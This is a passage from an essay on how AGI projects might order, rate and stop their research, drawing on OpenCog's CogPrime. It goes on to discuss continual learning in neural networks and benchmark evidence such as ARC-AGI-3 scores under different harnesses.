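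The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion about his own work in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then meet an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the finished parts. He now recommends starting with whatever yields the most information per unit of time. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 percent chance of success, while a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40 percent chance. If failures appear only at the end of a task, the easy task should come first. If they can appear at any moment, the hard task should come first by a small margin, because its failure rate is about 0.23 an hour, against 0.21 for the easy one. A team that can tell halfway through that a sub-problem is hopeless therefore has more reason to start with the hard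 ones.

Steinhardt reports that he went from making little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed. This is one person's experience, and most of his projects were far smaller than an AGI design.

Decades earlier, Boehm (1988) proposed a related method for software in *A spiral model of software development and enhancement*. The team works in repeated cycles driven by risk. In each cycle, it sets objectives, compares alternatives, identifies the largest risks, and builds a prototype or runs a simulation to reduce them before deciding what to build next and whether to continue. Spending rises with each cycle, so the team addresses the worst risks before it has spent much. Boehm warned that the method relies on the developers' skill at judging risk. An inexperienced team may describe the parts it understands in great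 detail and say little about the risky ones.

### When the builders are wrong about the odds

Boehm's warning applies to the ordering rule too, because the builders can only sort tasks by their own estimates, and the more they overestimate a task's chance of success, the later they may leave it. In the three-task example, suppose they wrongly believe that B has a 95 percent chance of success. Its ratio rises from 6 to 60, so they do C first and then B, and the expected time rises from 10.8 months to 13.2. If they give B a 99 percent chance, its ratio is 300 and they leave it until last, which raises the expected time to 17.8 months, almost as bad as the worst order.

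A partial remedy is to run a quick test on every part, including those that look safe. Steinhardt calls this de-risking and recommends de-risking all the components as far as possible before completing any of them. For example, before spending weeks preparing a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some by hand.

Testing sub-problems early can save a lot of time. Suppose a design has twenty sub-problems, each needing 6 months of work and having a 95 percent chance of success. If the team completes them one after another and stops at the first failure, the project lasts 77 months on average, and a project that fails lasts 53. Now suppose a two-week test of each sub-problem would expose four out of five failures. If the team runs these tests first, again stopping at the first failure, the overall average falls to 55 months, and the average for a project that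 fails falls to about 13. A project that succeeds takes 10 months longer because of the tests.

Such tests may not exist for CogPrime, since its components depend so heavily on one another. Steinhardt describes the same problem in ordinary experiments, where a fault in any one of three parts can ruin the result, so the researcher learns nothing until all three work.

He also suggests reducing it by testing the system with a "cheating" version of a component, one that uses information the real component won't have, to see how well everything else performs. The result is an upper limit on what the finished system could do. In CogPrime, a person could choose each inference step for PLN, the reasoning component, while the rest of the system tried to build something new from blocks. If the system still failed, better inference control would not have made it succeed.

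If inference control is the main doubt, though, the team should do the reverse and have people do the other components' work by hand. They could translate the teacher's sentences into Atoms and write the programs that MOSES (the program learner) was supposed to discover, while PLN chose its own inference steps over a memory of realistic size. The team could run this experiment years before the other components were ready. Even a good result wouldn't show whether PLN could use the messier output of the real components.

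### Rating how far a part has come

Large engineering programmes rate their parts on a scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA began to develop in the 1970s. John Mankins of NASA wrote the best-known definitions of the nine levels in 1995:

| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle |
| 2 | A proposed application |
| 3 | The critical function, in an experiment |
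| 4 | A component that works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A component that works in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype system that works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype that works in the place where people will use it |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests |
| 9 | A system that has succeeded in actual use |

The scale makes builders state their evidence. A builder who says a part "basically works" has to say whether it worked on a toy example, on realistic data or in daily use.

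Two further scales cover what this one leaves out. Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed integration readiness levels, which rate the link between two technologies. In the nine-level version, level 1 means the builders have identified an interface, level 3 means the two sides share a common language, and level 6 means each side can accept and translate the other's information for its intended use. In 1998, Mankins added a rating of the difficulty still ahead. It runs from I, where a normal research effort has about a 99 percent chance of success, through IV, where the chance is about 50 percent, to V, where success needs a fundamental breakthrough and the chance is at most 20 percent.

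Applied to two CogPrime components as they stood around 2012, the scales might give these results:

| | MOSES | PLN |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness for a narrow use | 9 (genetics, finance) | 4 (small examples) |
| Readiness for its role in CogPrime | 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty still ahead | IV | IV or V |

These ratings are judgements from the public record, and the builders could reasonably argue for one level higher or lower. The link between the two components would rate about 3, because both could read and write Atoms but the team had seen them help each other only in simple cases. Even if each component is rated IV for difficulty, the chance that both would eventually fill their roles is only about 25 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. Goertzel considered it very likely that the parts would work, so he would presumably have rated them II, or about 90 percent each. The disagreement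 is over how difficult the components are, and the scales can't settle it.

The two ratings for MOSES differ because a method can be mature for one kind of task and barely tried on another. To reflect this, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo's version of the scale for AI gives a technology a separate readiness level for each degree of generality. A translation system might be at level 9 for common phrases and much lower for any text on any subject. Alexander Lavin and colleagues published another version for machine learning in 2022 that includes "switchbacks", in which a team deliberately sends a component back to an earlier level after finding a problem. A scale that only goes up would suit AGI research badly, since joining two finished components can reveal that one needs a new design.

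The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, compared military projects that began with mature and immature technology in its 2006 assessment of major weapon programmes. Development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent over the first full estimate where the technology was immature at the start, and by 4.8 percent where it was mature. The Army's Comanche helicopter was an extreme case. The GAO reported in 1999 that its key technologies were at technology readiness levels 3 to 5 when the programme began, and that its costs had since roughly doubled and its schedule had slipped by 120 percent. The Army cancelled it in 2004.

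Immaturity is a plausible cause of the wide gap in the GAO's averages, because engineers who find a fault in one part late in development may have to redesign the parts around it. But it may not account for all of the extra cost. Programmes that start with unproven technology are often more ambitious in other ways, and their first estimates have less evidence behind them. An integrated AGI design would start much lower on the maturity scale than most of these programmes did.

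### Imagining the failure and listing the assumptions

Ratings help only with the parts on the list. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem to bring out doubts that nobody has written down. Before the project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading one aloud until the group has heard them all. People who would otherwise hesitate to criticise the plan can do so as part of the exercise.

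Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which doesn't quite support this. They examined people's explanations, including how many reasons they gave, but did not test whether the reasons were correct. They also found that the explanations depended more on whether people took the outcome as certain than on whether they placed it in the past or the future.

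Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem itself in 2010 by having 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, while others criticised the plan in the usual way or listed its advantages and disadvantages. Confidence in the plan fell most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as builders of AGI have usually been, but the experiment didn't show that the plan got better or that anyone found its real weakness.

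A pre-mortem tells people that the project *has* failed, which may be important because they can then explain the failure without having to believe it is likely. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues reported in 2000 that people who described a pessimistic scenario for their own task predicted much the same finishing date as before, because they didn't find the scenario plausible.

Participants in a 2010 pre-mortem on CogPrime would almost certainly have worried that the search would explode and that the money would run out, both of which Goertzel had already considered. They seem much less likely to have predicted that another method would learn language from text alone and make CogPrime's parser unnecessary. A pre-mortem collects worries people already half have, so it works best when some participants come from outside the project.

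Assumption-based planning starts from a written plan. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed the method for the US Army around 1990, when the end of the Cold War was overturning many of the Army's plans. Planners first find the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force them to change the plan, and ask which could fail within the life of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose a signpost, an event that would warn them it was failing. They also decide what they can do now to keep the assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails.

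CogPrime's plan for language assumed that the system could improve a ready-made parser through experience. A signpost that this assumption was failing might have been that the parser's accuracy stopped rising after the first 100,000 sentences, or that another program learned to parse as well without hand-written rules. The team could have tested the assumption with a small learning experiment before building on the parser. As a hedge, it could have kept the connection between language and memory simple enough to accept a different language component. This would have taken little work in 2010, and the project did eventually attach language models built by others.

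Nobody seems to have tested assumption-based planning in a controlled trial. The closest evidence comes from business. In an experiment published in 2020, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues gave 116 Italian start-up founders the same general training, but taught a randomly chosen half to state the assumptions behind their ideas as hypotheses and test them rigorously. Those founders performed better and switched to a different idea more often. In a larger study of 759 firms across four trials, founders with this training were also more likely to abandon their ideas. That last result may be the most relevant to an AGI project, although a founder can test an assumption about customers in a few weeks, while testing one about general intelligence may take years.

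### Whether anyone has a complete list

All of these methods are most useful when solving the listed sub-problems would add up to AGI. Builders often take this for granted. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, written for the AI company GoodAI, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) wrote that the work becomes more attainable when researchers divide it into simpler sub-problems "which we know how to tackle". Their examples include abilities like analysing images, storing data, using language and adapting to new things. A list of abilities describes the goal but doesn't show that anyone knows how to produce each one or combine them.

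Levin and Maas asked how outsiders could tell when AGI had become an engineering problem. At this stage, which they call the runway, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a very large project could finish the rest within several years. Their central idea is a problem's "surface area", the number of places where people can usefully work on it at once.

They propose six kinds of evidence that the surface area has grown. The most direct is a well-defined set of sub-problems that would produce AGI if researchers solved each one separately. The others are:

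- a known relationship between resources, such as computing power and data, and the resulting performance
- progress that depends more on equipment, which money can buy, than on discoveries
- several parallel approaches to each likely bottleneck
- fast feedback from experiments
- changes in the behaviour of companies and governments, which may know things that outsiders don't

CogPrime would have done poorly on most of these in 2010. It had no published list of sub-problems and could expect little early feedback, although it had possible substitutes for some components. If general intelligence is as "tricky", or sensitive to small details, as Goertzel and Wigmore suspected, the central criterion may be impossible to meet. Even if every sub-problem were solved separately, the solutions might not work together, and nobody could be sure the list was complete until the system worked.

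Levin and Maas acknowledge that their criteria are vague, and say that having precise ones would mean already knowing how close AGI was. They also allow that a runway may never appear, because a single final discovery might turn existing technology into AGI. In that case, the list of sub-problems would look incomplete until that discovery was made.

"Roadmap to a Roadmap", a 2020 paper, judged that the field had most likely not yet reached the runway, the stage at which a clear roadmap to AGI exists and a massive, well-funded effort could greatly shorten the remaining work. This was partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. The paper put a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project at about $80 billion a year and considered that beyond the means of private companies, but the argument is out of date because the largest technology companies now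 spend more than that. Their spending doesn't by itself show that the field has reached the runway, since a company may invest because it has a roadmap to AGI or because customers are paying for its existing products.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Finding the hard part early saves money only if the team acts on what it finds. X's Foghorn project developed a way to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Teller says the core technology was relatively straightforward and the difficulty was cost. If the team couldn't show that the fuel could compete on price within five years, X would stop investing. The team itself eventually ended the project to free resources for others. The rule worked because it depended on one observation, had a time limit and came from people who would benefit from stopping.

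Setting such a limit early seems to help. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people chose which product should receive more marketing money and then learned their choice was doing badly. Those who had set a minimum target in advance, below which they would change course, were less inclined to put more money into the failing product.

Setting a fair limit for research is harder, because lack of success can have several causes. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) mathematically models a researcher who doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is. A failed attempt may mean that the approach was bad, or that it was good and the problem needs more work. A researcher who knew the difficulty would never benefit from returning to an abandoned approach, but when the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches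 and returning to old ones.

Suppose each approach a researcher could try has an even chance of being valid, and the problem has an even chance of being easy or hard. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 80 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. After one year without success, the chance that the approach is valid falls from 50 to 33 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 60 percent. A second year on the same approach would then have an 11 percent chance of success, compared with 22 percent for a year on a new one, so the researcher should probably switch. But if later failures convinced the researcher that the problem was hard, the chance of success would be about 9 percent for a second year on the old approach and 10 percent for a first year on a new one. Since finding a new approach takes time and money, returning to the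 old one would be the better choice.

In Wu's model, beliefs about a component change only as people work on it, so a year without work is no evidence against it. A stopping rule for a poorly funded project should therefore count person-years rather than calendar time, because the team could always blame a missed date on lack of money.

When Goertzel estimated in 2008 that the work would take 3 to 10 years with adequate funding, he also gave something like a stopping threshold. If the estimate was wrong by a factor of 5, he wrote, he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile. A factor of 10 would give him pause, and he would seriously consider working on brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a totally different AGI design. He thought knowing what needed to be done was more important than knowing exactly how long it would take.

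Few builders say anything so specific. His tolerance for delay is defensible, because someone who is confident that a design will work and expects enormous benefits from AGI has good reason to continue even if it takes five times as long. But a long delay is also evidence that the design may not work, so his confidence should have fallen as the delay grew.

The threshold was also nearly impossible to reach, because ten times the estimate is 30 to 100 years of adequately funded work. Even if the money had arrived in 2008, the earliest possible date for a change of mind would have been 2038. It did not arrive, so on Goertzel's terms hardly any of that time had passed. Even in calendar years, the size of the overrun depends on which end of the range one uses. The Hyperon team's 2023 forecast put human-level AGI 18 to 25 years after the original estimate. The low end of that forecast is 6 times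 the low end of his 2008 range, and the high end is 2.5 times the high end.

He could have learned more, and sooner, from the first few sub-problems. Suppose the team chooses five of them and estimates a median of 6 person-months for each, with the same spread of durations as in the earlier example of twenty tasks (σ = 1). It agrees to reconsider the design if the five together use more than a fixed amount of labour. The chance that the rule makes it reconsider depends on how wrong the estimates are:

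| Limit for all five | Estimates correct | 5 times too short | 10 times too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 person-months | about 1% | about 75% | about 98% |
| 300 person-months | almost 0% | about 25% | about 75% |

Both limits rarely stop a team whose estimates are sound, but neither reliably separates an error of 5 from an error of 10, and Goertzel's decision rested on that distinction. The lower limit would usually have stopped him in a case where he wanted to continue, and the higher one would miss a quarter of the cases that should have made him reconsider. The test is also useless if the team picks its five easiest problems, so the team should use the first five under the ordering rule.

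For CogPrime, inference control would have been an obvious choice. If Goertzel expected it to take one PhD thesis, or about five person-years, his own factor of 10 gives a limit of 50 person-years. The team could have agreed in 2010 to replace the reasoning component if, after that much work, PLN still couldn't find ten-step everyday inferences in a memory of a million Atoms, and to abandon the design if no substitute did better. Without staffing records, an outsider can't tell whether the project had passed that limit by 2023.

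## Continual learning as the suspected hard part of current designs

CogPrime's most likely hidden obstacle was inference control. Many researchers suspect that the obstacle for today's neural networks, and for several designs meant to replace them, is continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use without losing earlier knowledge. For example, a nurse who moves to a new ward learns its routines in a few weeks and still knows how to take blood. But after training a large language model, developers normally freeze its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so a customer who corrects a mistake one day may have to correct it again the next.

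Researchers noticed the problem of continual learning decades ago, so only its difficulty is hidden. Solving it may require a new idea, or ordinary engineering may be enough.

### How new training damages old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. For each training example, the training procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce that error. The procedure does not check which other skills depend on that weight.

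A network with two weights is enough to show the damage. Its output is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Suppose both weights start at 1. The network already gives the right answer, 2, for the input (1, 1). We now train it on a new case, where the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Because the second input is zero, *w*₂ doesn't affect the output, so training leaves it unchanged. Training raises *w*₁ to 3, which makes the new answer right but changes the answer for (1, 1) from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4.

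The network could have kept both skills, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer in both cases. Training did not find that solution because the examples no longer included the old case. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a network addition facts involving the number one, then facts involving two, and it forgot the first set as it learned the second.

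The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, this leads to 3 and −1. Mixing is also why a language model can learn French and chess in one training run, where examples of both keep coming up. But a system that learned every day and replayed its whole past each time would do 1,000 days' worth of training on day 1,000.

Another remedy protects the weights that matter most to old skills. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

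total = new error + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is a weight's old value, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In our example, if λ and both importances are 1 and the new error is half the squared difference from the right answer, *w*₁ stops at 2. The new answer is then 2 when it should be 3, and the old one is 3 when it should be 2, so the penalty has spread the error over both skills. A network with billions of weights has much more room to avoid such conflicts, but it must still balance keeping old skills against learning new ones.

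Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each involving telling two kinds of image apart. With standard methods, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early in the series to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline. This keeps a network able to learn but doesn't by itself preserve what it has already learned.

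### Memory outside the weights

A frozen model can still use new information in three ways. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, may hold the whole conversation. A retrieval system can search a large store of documents and add relevant passages to the context window. The model can also write notes and read them later. In each case, the information affects the model's answers only while it is in the context window.

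For many purposes, giving a model written notes is better than changing its weights. A user can read, correct or delete a note, and adding one can't damage the model's existing skills, such as its French. A model with frozen weights can also do a kind of learning within its context, such as working out the rules of a game from the first few moves.

Notes are less suited to skills that nobody can put into words. A person can read an excellent description of riding a bicycle and still fall off. The amount of material is also a problem. An employee who takes in 10,000 words a day accumulates about 2.5 million in a working year, or roughly 3.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Summarizing that to fit a context of 175,000 tokens would mean discarding about 95 percent of it before anyone knows what next year's work will require. Retrieval keeps all of it, but helps only if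 the system searches for the right things.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 percent each, following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Both scored 4 out of 10 for retrieving what they already knew, because they recalled facts fluently but also made them up.

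The zero follows almost directly from the frozen weights, so it is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Hendrycks and colleagues treated long contexts and retrieval as ways of covering up the missing ability, so a later model could keep excellent notes on every customer and still score zero. If such notes counted, some products would already have scored above zero in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that the total score can mislead, since a system could reach 90 percent and still be crippled by amnesia.

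### LeCun's modules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, set out a modular design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Suppose a robot built this way has to make tea:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the kitchen from the cameras.
- **The world model** fills in what the cameras miss and predicts what would follow from each possible action.
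- **The cost module** rates the predicted states. Part of it is fixed, like pain or hunger, and part learns to predict future costs.
- **Short-term memory** holds the current and predicted states with their costs.
- **The actor** searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first one.
- **The configurator** adjusts all the other modules for the task and should divide "make tea" into smaller goals, such as filling the kettle.

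LeCun considered the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He wanted it to predict an abstract description of the next scene rather than every pixel, because a robot doesn't need to foresee each ripple in the water. This approach risks collapse, in which the network describes every scene with the same number, making its predictions always correct but useless. Training therefore has to force the descriptions to carry information and differ from scene to scene.

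He also called the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal. He did not specify how it would find the smaller goals.

Meta tested part of this design in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, succeeding in 80 percent of trials with a cup and 65 percent with a box. This is good evidence that such a model can support planning in an unfamiliar room. But the researchers gave the robot pictures of the intermediate goals, which the configurator is supposed to set in the full design.

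LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised more than $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research. The investment shows confidence in the approach, but to resolve the uncertainty about the configurator, the company would have to demonstrate a robot that chooses its own intermediate goals.

Continual learning is less prominent in LeCun's account, but his design needs it. One world model serves every task, so an update made while a robot learns to iron could damage the model's predictions about kettles.

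### Sutton's plan

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), puts continual learning at the centre. He published *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski in 2022. It has twelve steps, which they did not intend as a strict sequence:

| Steps | What researchers should develop | Dependence on continual learning |
|---|---|---|
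| 1–2 | Continual learning from given features, then a way to find new features | This is the problem itself |
| 3–4 | Continual prediction and control | Direct |
| 5–6 | The same for average reward and for tasks that never end | Direct |
| 7 | Planning for average reward | Partial, since researchers can study it with a given model |
| 8 | A first prototype that learns a model of the world and plans with it | Direct |
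| 9 | Better choices of what to explore and what to plan about | Partial |
| 10–11 | A system that sets its own subtasks, then the full Oak design | Direct |
| 12 | A system that increases another agent's intelligence | Through the earlier steps |

This order improves on OpenCog's roadmap by putting the suspected hard part first, in a setting simple enough for a small group to study, so a failure there would waste little work.

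In 2025 Sutton presented a fuller version of the final design, called OaK (Options and Knowledge), which builds abstractions in a repeating cycle of five steps. For example, a household robot might construct a feature that detects hot water. It then sets itself the subtask of making that feature true and learns an option for doing so, which is a way of acting plus a rule for when to stop. Next it learns a model of what usually happens when it uses the option, and finally it plans with that model. "Boil the water" can then be a single step in a longer plan, and new features can build on the old ones.

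Every weight in OaK also has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts from experience. A weight that supports a stable skill can change slowly while another changes quickly. Sutton acknowledged that the design still needs reliable continual deep learning and better ways to create new features. Both the options and their models are learned through continual deep learning. If the robot's "hot water" feature drifts while it learns about laundry, the subtask, the option, the model and every plan that uses them may fail together.

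Three years after the Alberta Plan, its first two steps were still delaying the eleventh. They have clearly been harder than a modest sub-problem, though the delay doesn't show that they are intractable.

### Voss's claim to be in development

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, argued that a general intelligence must learn incrementally and in real time, and that pre-trained models can't. They mentioned catastrophic forgetting as one weakness of neural networks. Voss's alternative design joins learning, memory and reasoning around one shared representation of knowledge and doesn't learn by backpropagation. He says it is past the research stage.

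A system that stores concepts separately can add one without overwriting the others. But it must still determine what a new fact implies for everything it has already stored. Cyc's staff faced this problem when their statements began to contradict each other.

In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says his 12-person team has taught the system to use language and reason roughly like a three- or four-year-old, in less than ten person-years, and is now working toward the level of a five-year-old. About half the team design its lessons and tests. He sees many specific problems ahead but no fundamental ones, and says 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months. That would add 75 to 100 person-years, less than the 165 in Goertzel's 2010 budget for a toddler-level system.

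The evidence for this is thin. Voss says the team validates each stage with its own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores, and an outsider can't tell what a "four-year-old level" means without them. His company has earned more than $100 million from an earlier commercial version, which shows the technology is useful, but he says that version relied on many hand-written rules, which the team has since removed. A convincing demonstration would be to teach the system something new every day for three months, with outsiders choosing the lessons, and then test it on the first week's material.

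### The case against designing modules

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against building human ideas about thinking into AI. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods based on what researchers know about a task. Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed this pattern. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher. But progress then levels off, and the knowledge gets in the way of methods that would scale.

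This implies that the builders of an integrated design may solve every module and still be outperformed by a system without those modules, which is a worse prospect for them than one module proving intractable. OpenCog's experience with language fits this well.

But Sutton also designs architectures, including OaK. This is consistent with his bitter lesson because OaK's parts are general procedures for learning and planning, with no built-in facts about particular domains. He also doesn't see language models as a clear example of the lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

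End-to-end learning, in which one training process shapes the whole system, removes some sub-problems. If there is no parser, nobody has to specify how it should pass its results to a logic engine. But at least one problem moves into the training process, which is how to add new knowledge without losing old knowledge. In CogPrime, adding an Atom about kettles leaves the Atom about cats in place. An end-to-end network stores everything in shared weights, which help it generalise so well but also lead to catastrophic forgetting, where new training can overwrite earlier learning.

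Developers have since dealt with the frozen weights by adding parts around the network, including search, note files and methods for summarising a long history. These look a lot like hand-designed modules. The Bitter Lesson suggests that learned methods will eventually replace them, and this may have begun, since companies now train models to use such parts. Engineers still choose the training data, the rewards and the contents of memory.

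### Three views of what remains

Goertzel thinks current models lack an essential idea. In 2026 he wrote that developers were achieving memory across sessions by adding scaffolding rather than improving the models. The lasting memory he wants would also record where each item came from. Besides Hyperon, he is backing FabricPC, a framework for training networks by predictive coding, which he expects to handle continual learning better than backpropagation does. He grants that predicting text could lead to general intelligence given unlimited resources, so his objection is about efficiency.

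The opposing view is that good engineering around a frozen model will be enough. A system doesn't have to remember as people do, any more than an aeroplane has to flap its wings. The developer can also retrain the model regularly, mixing in old data to prevent forgetting. OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so the weights change every few months. But retraining doesn't help a company whose private routines never enter the training data, so that company would still depend on notes.

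By early 2023, some people working on AI safety were already making a bolder claim, that no remaining obstacle would last more than about six months once somebody seriously tried to remove it. Continual learning looks like a counterexample, because researchers have worked on it since 1989. Defenders could reply that the effort became serious only when large companies started working on it. But unless they define serious effort in advance, they can always say that the six months started later.

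### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The strongest recent evidence comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed, so it measures how quickly the system learns each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

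OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. Part of the trouble was the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

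ARC Prize defended its choice. It told The Decoder that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. It now reports both conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for September 2026:

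| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Astra's weights were the same in both conditions, so the gap must come from what the harness preserved between moves. In the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but in the adapter this hardly mattered. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The model probably spent much of its effort in the Standard harness redoing reasoning from a few moves earlier.

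This supports the engineering view. A frozen model learned unfamiliar games, and at maximum effort in the adapter it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games. Better memory was not the only cause of progress, since Astra beat Sol by about 55 points in the Standard harness, more than the adapter added at maximum effort.

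But the gap is only weak evidence about continual learning. Everything Astra had to remember came from the game it was playing, and the benchmark didn't require it to use one game's lessons in another or to return to a game weeks later. Because the weights never changed, catastrophic forgetting couldn't occur. The adapter also changes both reasoning preservation and compaction, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize says that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world, and that Astra is not AGI.

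Later scores are higher still. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list doesn't identify the harness, and its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 is close to the adapter score, so comparing these scores with 62.7 would be misleading. They do suggest that OpenAI's methods aren't unique, and they leave the benchmark little room to measure further progress.

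A robotics benchmark published that month comes closer to testing what a system keeps from practice. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in changed rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. It did well on a toy piano, and all nine models navigated the warehouse perfectly. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack.

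Grasping was the persistent weakness. People learn it by practice and can hardly describe it, which fits the view that notes are not enough. But the robot's controls may be at fault. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's successes at standing bottles upright from five out of ten to ten out of ten, with no change to the model.

### A test that would separate the views

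A better test would last longer, and its later tasks would reuse skills from earlier ones. Suppose outsiders prepare 40 unfamiliar tasks and give them to a system one after another over eight weeks. Half have rules that fit in a page of notes, while the other half, such as controlling a simulated arm whose joints respond oddly, need practised judgement. The testers limit the computing time for each task so that the system can't reread or replay its entire history.

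The testers would run four groups: a frozen model with the best available notes, retrieval and compaction; a copy of that model that starts each task with an empty memory; a version whose weights change as it learns; and people. They would measure two things:

forgetting = average of (score just after learning a task − score on it in week eight)

transfer = average of (first score on a task − first score of the copy with an empty memory)

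They would also check whether the version with changing weights had become worse at languages, mathematics and other abilities it had at the start.

If engineering is enough, the frozen model with notes should match people on both measures, including the practised skills, and do as well in the last week as in the first. If a new idea is needed, the frozen model should do well early on and then fall behind as its history outgrows its context, and the version with changing weights should lose old skills. Under the six-month claim, every system may fail at first, but one must pass within six months of the first well-funded attempt. Supporters of the claim would have to agree on the start date before anyone saw the results.
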